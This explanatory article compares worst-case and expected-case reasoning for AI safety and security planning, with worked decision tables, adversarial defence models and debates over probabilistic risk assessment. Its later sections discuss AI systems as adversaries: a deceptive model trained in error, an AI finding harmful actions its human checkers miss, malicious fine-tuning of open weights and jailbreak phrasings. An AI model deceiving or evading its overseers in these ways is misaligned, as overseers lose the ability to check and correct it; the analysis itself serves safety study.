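# Worst-case and expected-case reasoning in AI safety and security planning

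## What worst-case and expected-case reasoning mean

Worst-case reasoning means judging a plan by its result under the most damaging condition in a stated set. Expected-case reasoning means judging a plan by its probability-weighted average result over all the conditions considered. Both are ways to choose a plan when nobody knows which condition will hold, and statisticians, economists and engineers have used both for decades. In AI safety, people apply both to decisions such as whether a company should publish a model that might help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. Engineers who have to protect the model usually ask what the strongest plausible attacker could do with it. Forecasters and policymakers usually ask how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do, and how much the precautions would cost.

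One proposal for dividing the work is to plan security against worst-case capabilities and to reason about expected outcomes in policy and forecasting.

Cryptography supplies a standard argument for the security half. As the essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* recounts it, cryptographers who wanted a way to communicate in private assumed an eavesdropper who reads every message. They knew that most messages have no eavesdropper. They made the assumption anyway, because a method that survives it also works in easier conditions, while a method built for easy conditions may fail in hard ones. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, makes a similar case for alignment, the technical problem of keeping a capable AI system's behaviour compatible with human values. Mainstream AI research reports average performance, and a good average can hide rare and severe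 failures. Alignment researchers may not follow the advice themselves: in Navaie's pilot survey, four of ten alignment papers reported worst-case or adversarial results. (Navaie coded the papers alone, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 69%.)

The usual argument for the policy half is about trade-offs. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, described worst-case thinking as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain, and objected that this covers only half of the cost-benefit equation. The economist Charles Manski gives a medical example in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). Aggressive treatment prevents more illness than watchful waiting but causes more side effects, so he argues that nobody can choose well between them without knowing the size of both effects. Some AI policy research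 already works this way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts on how severe they expect each risk to be if governments and companies carry on as usual. But Schneier is a security specialist, and he lists bad security among the results of worst-case thinking, so the proposed border between security and policy is in dispute.

### Three decision rules

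*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) sets out the three rules that decision theorists discuss most. Each rule needs a list of conditions that might hold, called states of nature, and a number $L(c,s)$ for the loss from option $c$ if condition $s$ holds.

A planner who can put a probability $\pi(s)$ on every condition can choose the option with the least expected loss:

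$$\min_{c} \sum_{s} \pi(s)\, L(c,s)$$

Versions of this rule date from the late 1700s. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald asked what a planner should do without any such probabilities. His minimax rule finds the largest loss that each option could bring and takes the option for which that figure is smallest:

$$\min_{c} \max_{s} L(c,s)$$

Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, suggested a different yardstick. The regret of an option in a given condition is the extra loss from having chosen it instead of whatever would have been best in that condition. Minimax regret takes the option whose largest regret is smallest:

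$$\min_{c} \max_{s} \left[\, L(c,s) - \min_{d} L(d,s) \,\right]$$

*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) compares rules of this kind by the axioms they satisfy. Nature, unlike an attacker, does not deliberately choose the most harmful move.

Suppose a company has finished a model and can release it openly, release it behind guardrails, or withhold it. Open release lets anyone download and retrain the model. Guardrails are technical or procedural measures that limit what an AI system does or who can use it for what. The losses below are invented and in arbitrary units.

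| Option | Loss without a serious attacker | Loss with a serious attacker | Expected loss if the attacker's probability is 0.001 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 920 |
| Guarded release | 5 | 100 | 5.1 | 100 | 20 |
| Withholding | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The three rules lead to different decisions. Open release has the smallest expected loss, and withholding has the smallest worst-case loss. Regret is measured against the best available loss in each column. Without an attacker, that loss is 0, so the regrets for open release, guarded release and withholding are 0, 5 and 80. With an attacker, it is 80, so the regrets are 920, 20 and 0. Guarded release therefore has the smallest maximum regret, at 20.

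The best choice depends on the range in which the probability of a serious attacker falls. If that probability is $p$, the expected losses are $1000p$ for open release, $5 + 95p$ for guarded release and 80 for withholding. Open and guarded release tie when $905p = 5$, at about 0.0055, and guarded release ties with withholding when $95p = 75$, at about 0.79. Between those two points, planners who minimise expected loss and planners who minimise regret both pick guarded release. They disagree only when $p$ is below the first point or above the second. Wrongly choosing open release can add much more expected loss than wrongly choosing guarded release. At a probability of 0.001, the expected loss from guarded release is about 4 units higher than from open release, while at 0.05 it is about 40 units lower.

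Wald thought minimax was reasonable when a prior probability distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) quotes this passage along with Savage's reply. Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" and pointed out that in some problems no amount of evidence could change the choice it leads to. The table shows why. If a year of testing cut the attacker's probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion, withholding would still have the smallest maximum loss, as long as the attacker stayed on the list.

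Regret avoids some of this pessimism because it compares each option with what was achievable in the circumstances. (Minimax and minimax regret give the same choice when the best achievable loss is the same in every condition, but here it is 0 in one and 80 in the other.) The statistician Herman Chernoff, the best-known critic of minimax regret, objected in 1954 that adding an option nobody would pick can change which of the other options is chosen. Suppose the table also included a crash programme of defences, with a loss of 500 if no attacker appears and only 10 if one does, because the defences then also stop attacks unrelated to the model. The best achievable loss under attack drops to 10, which raises the guarded release's largest regret to 90. Withholding's largest regret is still 80, so the rule now selects withholding. *Econometrics For Decision Making* answers that violating Chernoff's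 axiom is harmless in itself, since it does not lead the planner to choose an option that another option matches or beats in every condition. That is true, but someone who can add options to the agenda could still use this to change the planner's choice.

Minimax regret can also favour a mixture of options. In Manski's medical illustration, a health planner gives one treatment to part of the population and another to the rest, which limits the damage from being wrong about either. In the original table, giving about 84% of users guarded access and the rest none would reduce the largest regret from 20 to about 17. This assumes that losses shrink in proportion to the share of people with access. That is plausible for medical treatment but doubtful here, since one attacker among the 84% may do all the damage.

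All three rules need the list of conditions, but only expected loss also needs their probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) found that AI risk researchers often build scenarios and quantify risks separately. A planner can then have a detailed list of conditions but no probabilities, which makes them more likely to default to minimax.

### Four senses of "worst case"

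People who agree on a rule may still mean different things by the worst case. In its loosest sense, the phrase covers anything logically possible. Schneier calls this "possibilistic" thinking and objects that it can support any position or its opposite. A new nuclear plant might melt down, but without the plant the power might run short and society collapse. Minimax answers part of this objection because it compares the largest loss from every option, including holding back. But if any conceivable condition may be added to the list, someone can always change the minimax choice by adding another. For example, the table could include a third condition in which defenders urgently need the model, with losses of 0 for open release, 10 for guarded release and 2,000 for withholding. The minimax choice would then change from withholding to guarded release.

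*Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty* (Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled, 2006) shows the same problem mathematically. It models a government that has only a poor estimate of the likelihood and damage of an attack. The model puts no limit on the error in that estimate, so there is no worst case until the planner decides how large an error to guard against. Manski requires the list of possible conditions to be credible, meaning that it rests on plausible theory and available data. He concedes that decision theory deals only with "known unknowns" and cannot help with conditions that nobody thought to list.

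Security engineers limit the worst case with a threat model, a statement of who might attack and with what resources, access and aims. The worst case is then the worst that this attacker could do. Cryptographers, for example, assume an eavesdropper who can read every message sent but does not have the key stored on the recipient's computer. No encryption scheme would work against an attacker who also had the key. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked within similar limits when it reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. The tests examined whether someone could retrain the model to reach OpenAI's "High" danger thresholds "under certain threat models". Minimax gives a definite answer in such cases because the threat model limits the possibilities to consider.

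In the tests, "worst case" was used in another sense, to mean the most that a model can be made to do. For OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), researchers used what they call malicious fine-tuning to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The version presented at a machine-learning conference reports that the retrained model still did less well than OpenAI's closed model o3. This worst case is a maximum over training methods and does not account for an attacker, a victim or a loss. METR said that its review did not judge the merits of releasing the weights.

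Finally, the worst case may mean a bad percentile, such as the loss exceeded by only one outcome in a hundred or one in a million. Calculating a percentile requires probabilities, so this approach is closer to expected-case reasoning than its name suggests. The result also depends heavily on the cut-off. With an attacker probability of 0.001, the 99th-percentile loss from open release is 0, but the 99.95th-percentile loss is 1,000.

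Safety engineers often express the same idea as an upper limit on the probability of harm, and a planner who uses this method chooses to accept the remaining risk. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use) for the claim that harm without human malice has a probability below 1 in 20,000. Half of that limit is for mistakes and half is for scheming by the AI agent. Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Navaie cites this figure only as an analogy, because AI alignment has no comparable record of failures from which to calculate one.

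Some authors also use "worst-case AI safety" as the name of a research field. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* defines it as work to reduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. This use of the term reflects a view about which outcomes matter most, and someone who holds that view could still use expected-case reasoning throughout their work.

### Mean, median and most likely outcome

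"Expected" can also mislead, because in everyday speech it refers to what will probably happen. In decision theory, the expected loss is the mean, the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. With the open release, the company loses either nothing or 1,000. At an attacker probability of 0.001, the expected loss is 1, while the most likely loss and the median are both 0. At a probability of 0.3, the expected loss is 300, but the most likely loss and the median are still 0. A policymaker who plans for the most likely outcome will therefore spend nothing on guarding against an attack that has a three-in-ten chance of happening.

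The best single prediction among the three figures depends on how errors are penalized. *Econometrics For Decision Making* gives the standard result that the mean is best if the penalty grows with the square of the error, and the median is best if it grows in proportion to the error. The most likely value is best if every error carries the same penalty, regardless of size.

Forecasts of dates show how the most likely date, the median and the mean can differ. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained the choice of year. The timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication his median had moved later, but the team still saw 2027 as close to the single most likely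 year. These views are consistent because a development can come only a little sooner than the most likely date but very much later, which makes the median later than the most likely date. The mean would be later still, and for anyone who gives some probability to "never", there is no mean date.

### Capability, propensity and harm

For AI systems, the loss figures in a decision table often start from tests of the model. These tests measure capability, which is what a system can do when someone tries hard to make it do it, and propensity, which is how often it does something in ordinary conditions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that can instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but does not do so. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) similarly distinguishes the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours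 it may show while completing them.

There is evidence that capability and propensity vary separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to give opinions beyond one's knowledge. It found that among systems with similar capabilities, propensities predicted differences in task performance. The propensities it measured are only distantly related to helping with an attack. *PropensityBench* (2025) is more relevant because it tests whether AI agents choose dangerous tools under pressure. It found that general capability is largely independent of safety propensity.

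*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses the vocabulary of safety engineering, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A dangerous capability is a hazard in this sense. To assess the risk, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends also assessing a system's propensity to use its capabilities. It acknowledges that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

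Harm from misuse by a person requires at least four steps: someone tries, the model helps, the attempt succeeds, and the success does damage. The loss of 1,000 in the table could combine a one-in-ten chance that the model helps, a one-in-two chance that the attempt then succeeds, and damage of 20,000 if it does. The 1,000 is then an average over what happens once an attacker appears. If success and failure are counted as separate cases, the worst-case loss from open release is 20,000. The one-in-ten chance is also a propensity of the model, which an attacker with the weights can change. If retraining makes the model help every time, the average loss under attack rises to 10,000, and the expected loss of open release, at the same attacker probability of 0.001, rises from 1 to 10. The expected loss of the guarded release stays at about 5 if its guardrails prevent the retraining. A planner who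 cares only about expected loss therefore now prefers the guarded release too, but had to know how the model could behave in the worst case, after retraining, to calculate that loss correctly.

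## Why an intelligent adversary changes the calculation

The expected-loss rule treats the probability of each condition as fixed. This is reasonable for earthquakes and equipment failures, since reinforcing buildings in one city does not make an earthquake in another more likely. The assumption fails against a strategic adversary, who observes the defence and chooses the most effective attack against it. When a defender strengthens one weak point, the attacker moves to another, so the probability of an attack on each point depends on the defence.

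Suppose a defender spends an amount $x_i$ on each weak point $i$, which leaves a loss of $L_i(x_i)$ if something goes wrong there. If chance decides where that happens, with probability $p_i$ for each point, the expected loss is a sum:

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(x_i)$$

If an adversary who wants to do as much damage as possible decides, the loss is a maximum:

$$\max_i L_i(x_i)$$

The maximum is still an expected loss, but with all the probability on the worst point. Savage's complaint that minimax is too pessimistic has less force here, because minimax amounts to a forecast of what this attacker will do. The same applies to AI models. Suppose a chatbot refuses a dangerous request in 99 out of 100 phrasings. Someone who picks a phrasing at random gets an answer 1% of the time, while someone who knows which phrasing works gets an answer every time. (Whether an AI system can itself be a strategic adversary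 is a separate question.)

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) gives the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 as an example. Terrorists used an airline in Malta with minimal security procedures to check in a bag containing a bomb. Handlers transferred the bag to a Pan Am feeder flight in Frankfurt and then to Flight 103 in London. Neither airport inspected it, because each assumed that the airport of origin had. The flight was only as secure as the checks in Malta, however carefully Heathrow screened its own passengers' bags.

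### Concentrating or spreading defences

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) shows how to divide a limited budget among sites that face either chance or a strategic attacker, assuming that each extra unit spent at a site does as much good as the one before. Against chance, the best policy is to concentrate the budget on the sites where it reduces harm most. Against an attacker, it is to spread the budget to reduce the possible damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing money proportionally.

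An invented example shows how much the two policies can differ. The loss from a failure would be 100 at a port, 60 at a power plant and 40 at a bridge. One of them will fail, with a probability of 0.2 for the port, 0.5 for the power plant and 0.3 for the bridge. The defender has 60 units to spend, and each unit spent on a site reduces the loss there by one unit.

| Use of the 60 units | Remaining loss (port, power plant, bridge) | Expected loss under chance | Loss if an attacker chooses |
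|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 100, 60, 40 | 62 | 100 |
| All on the power plant | 100, 0, 40 | 32 | 100 |
| In proportion to the losses | 70, 42, 28 | 43.4 | 70 |
| Levelling | 50, 50, 40 | 47 | 50 |

If chance determines which site is hit, a unit spent on the power plant saves 0.5 on average, compared with 0.3 for the bridge and 0.2 for the port, so the power plant should get the whole budget. But an attacker who sees that the port is undefended will attack it and cause a loss of 100, as if the defender had spent nothing. To limit the loss an attacker can cause, the defender should spend 40 units on the port, which reduces the possible loss there to 60, the same as at the power plant, and then divide the remaining 20 equally between the two. The bridge needs nothing, because an attack there would cause a loss of only 40, less than at either of the other sites.

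Levelling the defences raises expected loss by 15 units if there is no attacker and lowers it by 50 if there is one. Each unit moved from the power plant to the port raises the expected loss under chance by 0.3 and lowers the attacker's best result by 1. If $q$ is the probability that an attacker rather than chance picks the site, the move is worthwhile when $q > 0.3(1-q)$, which means $q$ above about 0.23. Above that point, a planner who minimises expected loss would level the defences completely, and below it they would put everything into the power plant. So expected-case reasoning can lead a planner to the worst-case allocation even if they aren't sure that an attacker exists.

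Secrecy would not improve on the levelled defence in this example, because an attacker who tossed a coin to choose between the port and the power plant would cause an average loss of at least 50 however the defender divided the budget. Secrecy would help against an attacker who always attacks the more valuable site. The defender could then spend all 60 units on the port and reduce the loss to 40. But if that attacker turned out to have studied the defences, they would attack the unprotected power plant and cause a loss of 60.

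### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also keep trying. If a safeguard fails on each attempt with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one failure in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.1% over 1,000 ordinary inputs and about 63% over a million attempts by an attacker. To keep the attacker's chance of success at 0.1% over a million attempts, the defender would need a failure rate of about one in a billion, or a way to stop the attacker after the first 1,000 attempts.

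An attacker is more dangerous than the public because every attempt asks for something dangerous and only one needs to succeed. A popular chatbot also receives many millions of ordinary messages, and at the same failure rate it will probably fail on some of them. But most of these failures do little harm, because most ordinary messages do not ask for anything dangerous.

Real attempts are seldom independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. If a model always responds to the same input in the same way, repeating a failed attempt a million times achieves nothing. But an attacker who learns from failures may need far fewer attempts than the formula implies. Suppose exactly one of a million candidate inputs works, and each attempt lets the attacker rule out half of the remaining candidates. The attacker can then find the working input in about 20 attempts. A defender who tested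 randomly chosen inputs would measure the same failure rate, one in a million, whether the attacker repeats one input or learns from each failure.

Attackers can also wait instead of trying repeatedly. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who acts only on days when the chance of success is above some threshold. Suppose each day's chance is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An attacker who picks a day at random succeeds half the time, while one who waits for a chance of at least 0.9 succeeds 95% of the time, after an average wait of ten days. The defence is the same in both cases, so the analyst can't give a single probability that an attack succeeds without specifying how patient the attacker is.

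### The dispute over probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for systems such as nuclear reactors. They draw a tree of the events that could lead to an accident, estimate a probability for each branch, and multiply the probabilities along each path. The US Department of Homeland Security applied the method to bioterrorism in 2006 and modelled terrorists' decisions as random events. A National Academies committee objected that the probabilities did not depend on how much damage the attack would do. It advised against basing decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected this and other faults. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) accepted that the method had worked for natural and engineering hazards, but pointed out that terrorists and hostile states can observe a country's vulnerabilities.

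Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the method in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They calculated risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times the damage if it does, and considered the resulting expected loss a useful first indicator. They argued that all probabilities are conditional on what the assessor currently knows, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from natural or engineered systems in this respect. This argument has some merit, because a defender who is unsure of an attacker's plans can express that uncertainty as a probability, as a forecaster does with a storm, and has to divide the budget on some basis.

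Brown and Cox replied that the estimates themselves can change what the attacker does. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they may be too difficult, and carries out the third. The two attacks that the experts considered most likely now have a probability of zero. A different attacker, who has little idea what will work, might copy whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed. Any ranking, even a random one, would then have predicted the attack correctly.

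Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem if the attacker can do research. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. The attacker cares only about success. A successful attack kills a million people if there is no defence. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, which cuts the deaths from that attack to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000.

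In a conventional assessment, the defender would prepare heavily for B because it looks like the attacker's better option. But light defence against both attacks saves more lives if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker uses A, for which a defender who concentrated on B has not prepared. On average, heavy defence against B then saves 540,000 lives, and light defence against both saves 576,000. The table gives the expected deaths that follow from Brown and Cox's figures for three states of the attacker's knowledge. In the last row, the attacker chooses A if both attacks would work and does not attack if neither would.

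| What the attacker can find out first | Expected deaths with heavy defence of B | Expected deaths with light defence of both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Heavy defence of B is better only if the attacker can learn nothing useful. A defender who does not know what the attacker can find out has no single correct probability for either attack. Brown and Cox therefore recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose largest expected loss is smallest across all the probabilities that the attacker's knowledge might produce. Light defence of both is the choice here, with at most 144,000 expected deaths against 342,000 for heavy defence of B. The method combines expected-case and worst-case reasoning by averaging over whether an attack succeeds, which neither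 side controls, and taking the worst case over what the attacker knows.

Brown and Cox also say that the defender's risk in this example is lowest when the attacker can research both attacks, because only then is there a chance (28%) that no attack takes place. The expected number of attacks is lowest in that case, but expected deaths are not. Without any defence, expected deaths are 600,000 if the attacker learns nothing and 720,000 if the attacker can research both, because in the second case every attack that goes ahead succeeds.

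Past data can mislead the defender as well. In another of their examples, attack A has succeeded in 46% of past attempts and attack B in 11%, so A appears to need the stronger defence. But elite attackers made most of the attempts at A, and ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at B. B is easier for both groups, since elite attackers succeed 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, and ordinary attackers succeed 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. If the defender strengthens the defence against A and the attackers switch to B, they succeed roughly twice as often. Someone who ranks a chatbot's weak points by how often past attempts at misuse succeeded could make the same mistake, if skilled and unskilled attackers prefer different methods.

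Ezell answered in a letter that intelligence analysts assessing the probability of an attack do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that the alternatives would work at full scale. He also mentioned a US programme that required 80% accuracy in forecasting political crises. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, responded that analysts cannot account for knowledge that only the attackers have, and that one small counterexample disproves a general claim. On the forecasting programme, they quoted an evaluation which found that simple models could come close to the required accuracy mainly by predicting that current conditions would continue, which would mean missing the start and end of every conflict.

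A counterexample refutes the general claim but does not show how often real assessments go wrong in this way, so Ezell's question about scale is fair. The two sides also disagree less than their tone suggests. Brown and Cox reached 576,000 by multiplying probabilities by lives saved, which is ordinary expected-case reasoning. They also accept that analysts can use decision trees or game trees to model what an attacker may learn. They object to estimating the probability of each attack first and choosing the defence afterwards.

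*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) applies both approaches to screening shipping containers for radiological material. Merrick and Parnell found it difficult to judge the probabilities of an attacker's decisions directly, particularly because the attacker adapts to the defence. Modelling the attacker's choice breaks this judgement into smaller parts and shows how the risk shifts when the defence changes.

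### Attackers with costs and aims

Game models treat the attacker as a decision-maker too. The National Academies committee described one with three stages. The defender makes investments $d$ that are too large to hide, such as buying 100 million doses of an anthrax vaccine. The attacker observes them and picks the attack $a$ that will do the most expected damage. The defender then limits the damage with whatever measures $m$ the earlier investments have made possible. If $D$ is the expected damage before these measures and $M$ is the amount they remove, the defender's problem is

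$$\min_{d}\,\max_{a}\,\min_{m}\,\left[\,D(d,a)-M(d,a,m)\,\right]$$

The committee acknowledged that this is very conservative, but added that "that is what good management does". It also argued that the defender has little to fear from being wrong about the attacker's aims, because an attacker who wants something other than maximum damage will do less damage. The calculated loss is therefore an upper limit, but the defence that achieves it may still be the wrong choice. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example wants to destroy the bridge for symbolic reasons and has no interest in the port or the power plant. The levelled defence leaves a loss of 40, which is below the limit of 50. But spending 40 units on the bridge would have reduced the loss to zero, with 20 units left over.

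In Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, the attacker also has costs and can decide not to attack at all. The attacker chooses a level of effort $a$ after seeing how much the defender has spent, $d$. In their main illustration the probability of damage is

$$P(a,d)=\frac{a}{10(a+d+c)}$$

where $c$ is the security that the target had to begin with. The probability rises with effort, falls with defence, and never exceeds one in ten. If damage is worth $u$ to the attacker and each unit of effort costs one unit, the attacker maximises $u\,P(a,d)-a$. The best level of effort is then

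$$a^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{u(d+c)}{10}}-d-c$$

as long as this is positive. Once $d$ reaches $u/10-c$, attacking is no longer worthwhile. The defender knows this and chooses $d$ to minimise the expected damage plus the cost of the defence. The table works out the results with $c=1$ for several of the values that Zhuang and Bier use.

| Value of damage to the attacker | Cost of damage to the defender | Best spending on defence | Attacker's effort | Probability of damage | Spending needed for full deterrence |
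|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 500 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 500 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 5% | 49 |
| 500 | 25 | 0 | 6.1 | 8.6% | 49 |

An attacker who values the damage at 5 never attacks, so any defence would be wasted. The defender should deter an attacker who values it at 25, because doing so is cheap. When the damage is worth 500 to both sides, the defender could deter the attacker completely by spending 49, but it is better to spend 11.5 and accept a 5% probability of damage, for a total expected cost of 36.5. If the target is worth only 25 to the defender, the best choice is no defence at all, even though an attack is certain.

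The third row also shows how an attacker can respond to a defence by trying harder. With no defence, an attacker who values the damage at 500 puts in 6.1 units of effort, and with the best defence this roughly doubles to 12.5. The defence therefore cuts the probability of damage from 8.6% to only 5%, while an analyst who assumed that the effort would stay the same would expect 3.3%. Beyond 11.5 units of defence, the attacker's effort starts to fall.

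In this kind of model, the defender usually does better by advertising the defence, because it cannot deter an attacker who does not know about it. The National Academies committee made an exception for the ability to limit damage after an attack, which is worth hiding if knowing about it would lead the attacker to choose a more harmful attack.

The case for defending everything is weaker when there are many targets, because the attacker can redirect effort to whichever ones remain exposed. In one of Zhuang and Bier's examples, a target is worth protecting against terrorism when it is the only one. When they add another target that the attacker values thirty times as much, the defender does better to protect the original target against natural disasters alone. They suggested that the Department of Homeland Security may have put too much emphasis on terrorism compared with natural disasters.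 (They did not extend this criticism to intelligence work and border security, which protect many targets at once.)

Zhuang and Bier offered their model for qualitative insight and did not expect its numbers to guide specific decisions, because the inputs are hard to estimate. They also assumed that each side knows the other's costs and aims. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes an alternative, adversarial risk analysis, which combines game theory with risk analysis and drops this assumption. The defender instead assigns probabilities to what the attacker might do, taking into account how the attacker is likely to reason.

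The consequences of misjudging the attacker depend on how much the defender could lose. Suppose the defender who would lose 500 does not know whether the attacker values the damage at 25 or at 500. If they prepare for the determined attacker and face the half-hearted one, they spend 10 units more than they needed to. If they make the opposite mistake, their total expected cost is only about 4 units higher than it had to be, so assuming the stronger attacker is the more expensive error. If the defender would lose 5,000, however, it is worth paying 49 to deter the determined attacker completely. Overrating the attacker then wastes 47.5 units, while underrating them costs about 340.

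## Whether AI systems themselves should be treated as adversaries

So far the attackers have been people. An AI system could also work against its developers, and some alignment researchers think developers should plan as if it will. Others object that the comparison with an attacker is misleading, because the training process that produces an AI system has no wish to defeat anyone.

People who favour comparing AI systems to adversaries often appeal to a habit of thought from computer security. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) wrote that good engineers think about how to make things work, while people with the security mindset think about how to make them fail. His example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove the items are theirs. When he first heard of it, he suggested painting it on somebody else's valuables and calling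 the police.

Bridge engineers think about failure too, as a reader of the essay objected. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article in an online encyclopedia, explains what is different about security. A bridge engineer needs a design $d$ that works. A cryptographer needs a design that resists every attack $a$ an opponent could find:

$$\exists d:\ \text{works}(d)\qquad\qquad \exists d\ \forall a:\ \text{resists}(d,a)$$

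Cryptographers who have seen a thousand attacks fail still do not know that the next one will fail too.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, applied the idea to AI. Its *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* criticises writers on AI safety for asking how a solution will work when they should ask how it will fail. It also warns against endless scepticism and says researchers must still think in probabilities. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, describes "ordinary paranoia", the ability to imagine adversaries, as the easier half of the mindset. Many programmers have that half, but MIRI warns that they can overestimate their own safety because they overlook the other.

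### Six reasons to assume the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris lists six arguments for making worst-case assumptions and says that people often confuse them. Mary Phuong, who discussed the essay with him, proposed separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to work on the cases where they do. Even if evidence suggests that a disaster is unlikely, it may still be worth working on.

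One reason to expect a bad outcome is that something is searching for ways to defeat the plan. Shlegeris imagines ten clever people checking the proposed actions of an AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. The AI will probably find a harmful action that all ten miss, even though such actions are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, because it is looking for them. To rebut this argument, a critic has to show that nothing is selecting for such actions, that none exist, or that they are too hard for this adversary to find.

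A bad outcome can also be likely because most possibilities are bad. Shlegeris's example is an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that training has more ways to produce a deceptive AI than a reliably aligned one. This reasoning applies even if no one is looking for the bad result, but it depends on bad results being common, so evidence that they are not can defeat it. If half the models that training might produce were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be about half.

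Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggested correcting for optimism. People tend to underestimate how long their projects will take and what will go wrong, so alignment researchers probably do too. A record of accurate forecasts would defeat this argument, as would evidence that people in the field are too pessimistic. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky about much else, gave an example of such pessimism. Yudkowsky had assumed that generative adversarial networks, a method for training image generators, could not have worked on the first try. According to their inventor, they did, after less than a day's work. A single example is weak evidence about the whole field, but it shows that the correction could be needed in either direction.

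The other three reasons concern what to work on. One is that researchers may want a solution that holds in as many conditions as possible, like the cryptographers who assume an eavesdropper on every message. Some alignment researchers design training methods on the assumption that they will have no tools for understanding a model's internal workings. They do not believe this, but they want an alternative in case the tools turn out to be inadequate. The assumption can therefore be too gloomy and still be useful, unless it makes the problem impossible to solve. A solution that nobody would use because it costs so much more than its rivals is not much better than having no solution.

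Failures that are individually unlikely can also be worth preventing if there are many of them. Shlegeris mentions a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and corrupts the labels. He thinks this is unlikely but guesses that there are about a hundred other scenarios as plausible. If a hundred independent failures each have a probability of 0.1%, the chance that at least one happens is about 10%, and at 1% each it is about 63%. The case for addressing each failure is weaker if they are much less likely than this, or if one precaution would prevent most of them.

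Small failures are also worth fixing because someone may exploit them. Arbital retells the story of companies that sent automated emails with a made-up return address at donotreply.com, assuming that any replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered the domain and received the replies, including some that contained bank statements and information about military bases.

### The leverage argument

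The last of Shlegeris's reasons is that effort may make the most difference in situations that are worse than expected. Let $x$ be the progress made on alignment minus the difficulty of the problem. Shlegeris supposes that the probability of success, $s$, follows a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S:

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The effect of a little more progress is the slope of the curve:

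$$\frac{ds}{dx}=s(1-s)$$

The slope is 0.25 when the probability of success is 50%, and 0.0099 when it is 1% or 99%. A little extra progress is therefore about 25 times as valuable at 50% as at either extreme. The table also shows the effect of a large advance, which raises $x$ by one unit.

| Probability of success now | Slope, $s(1-s)$ | Gain from one unit of progress, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
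| 1% | 0.0099 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 13.2 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 23.1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.6 |

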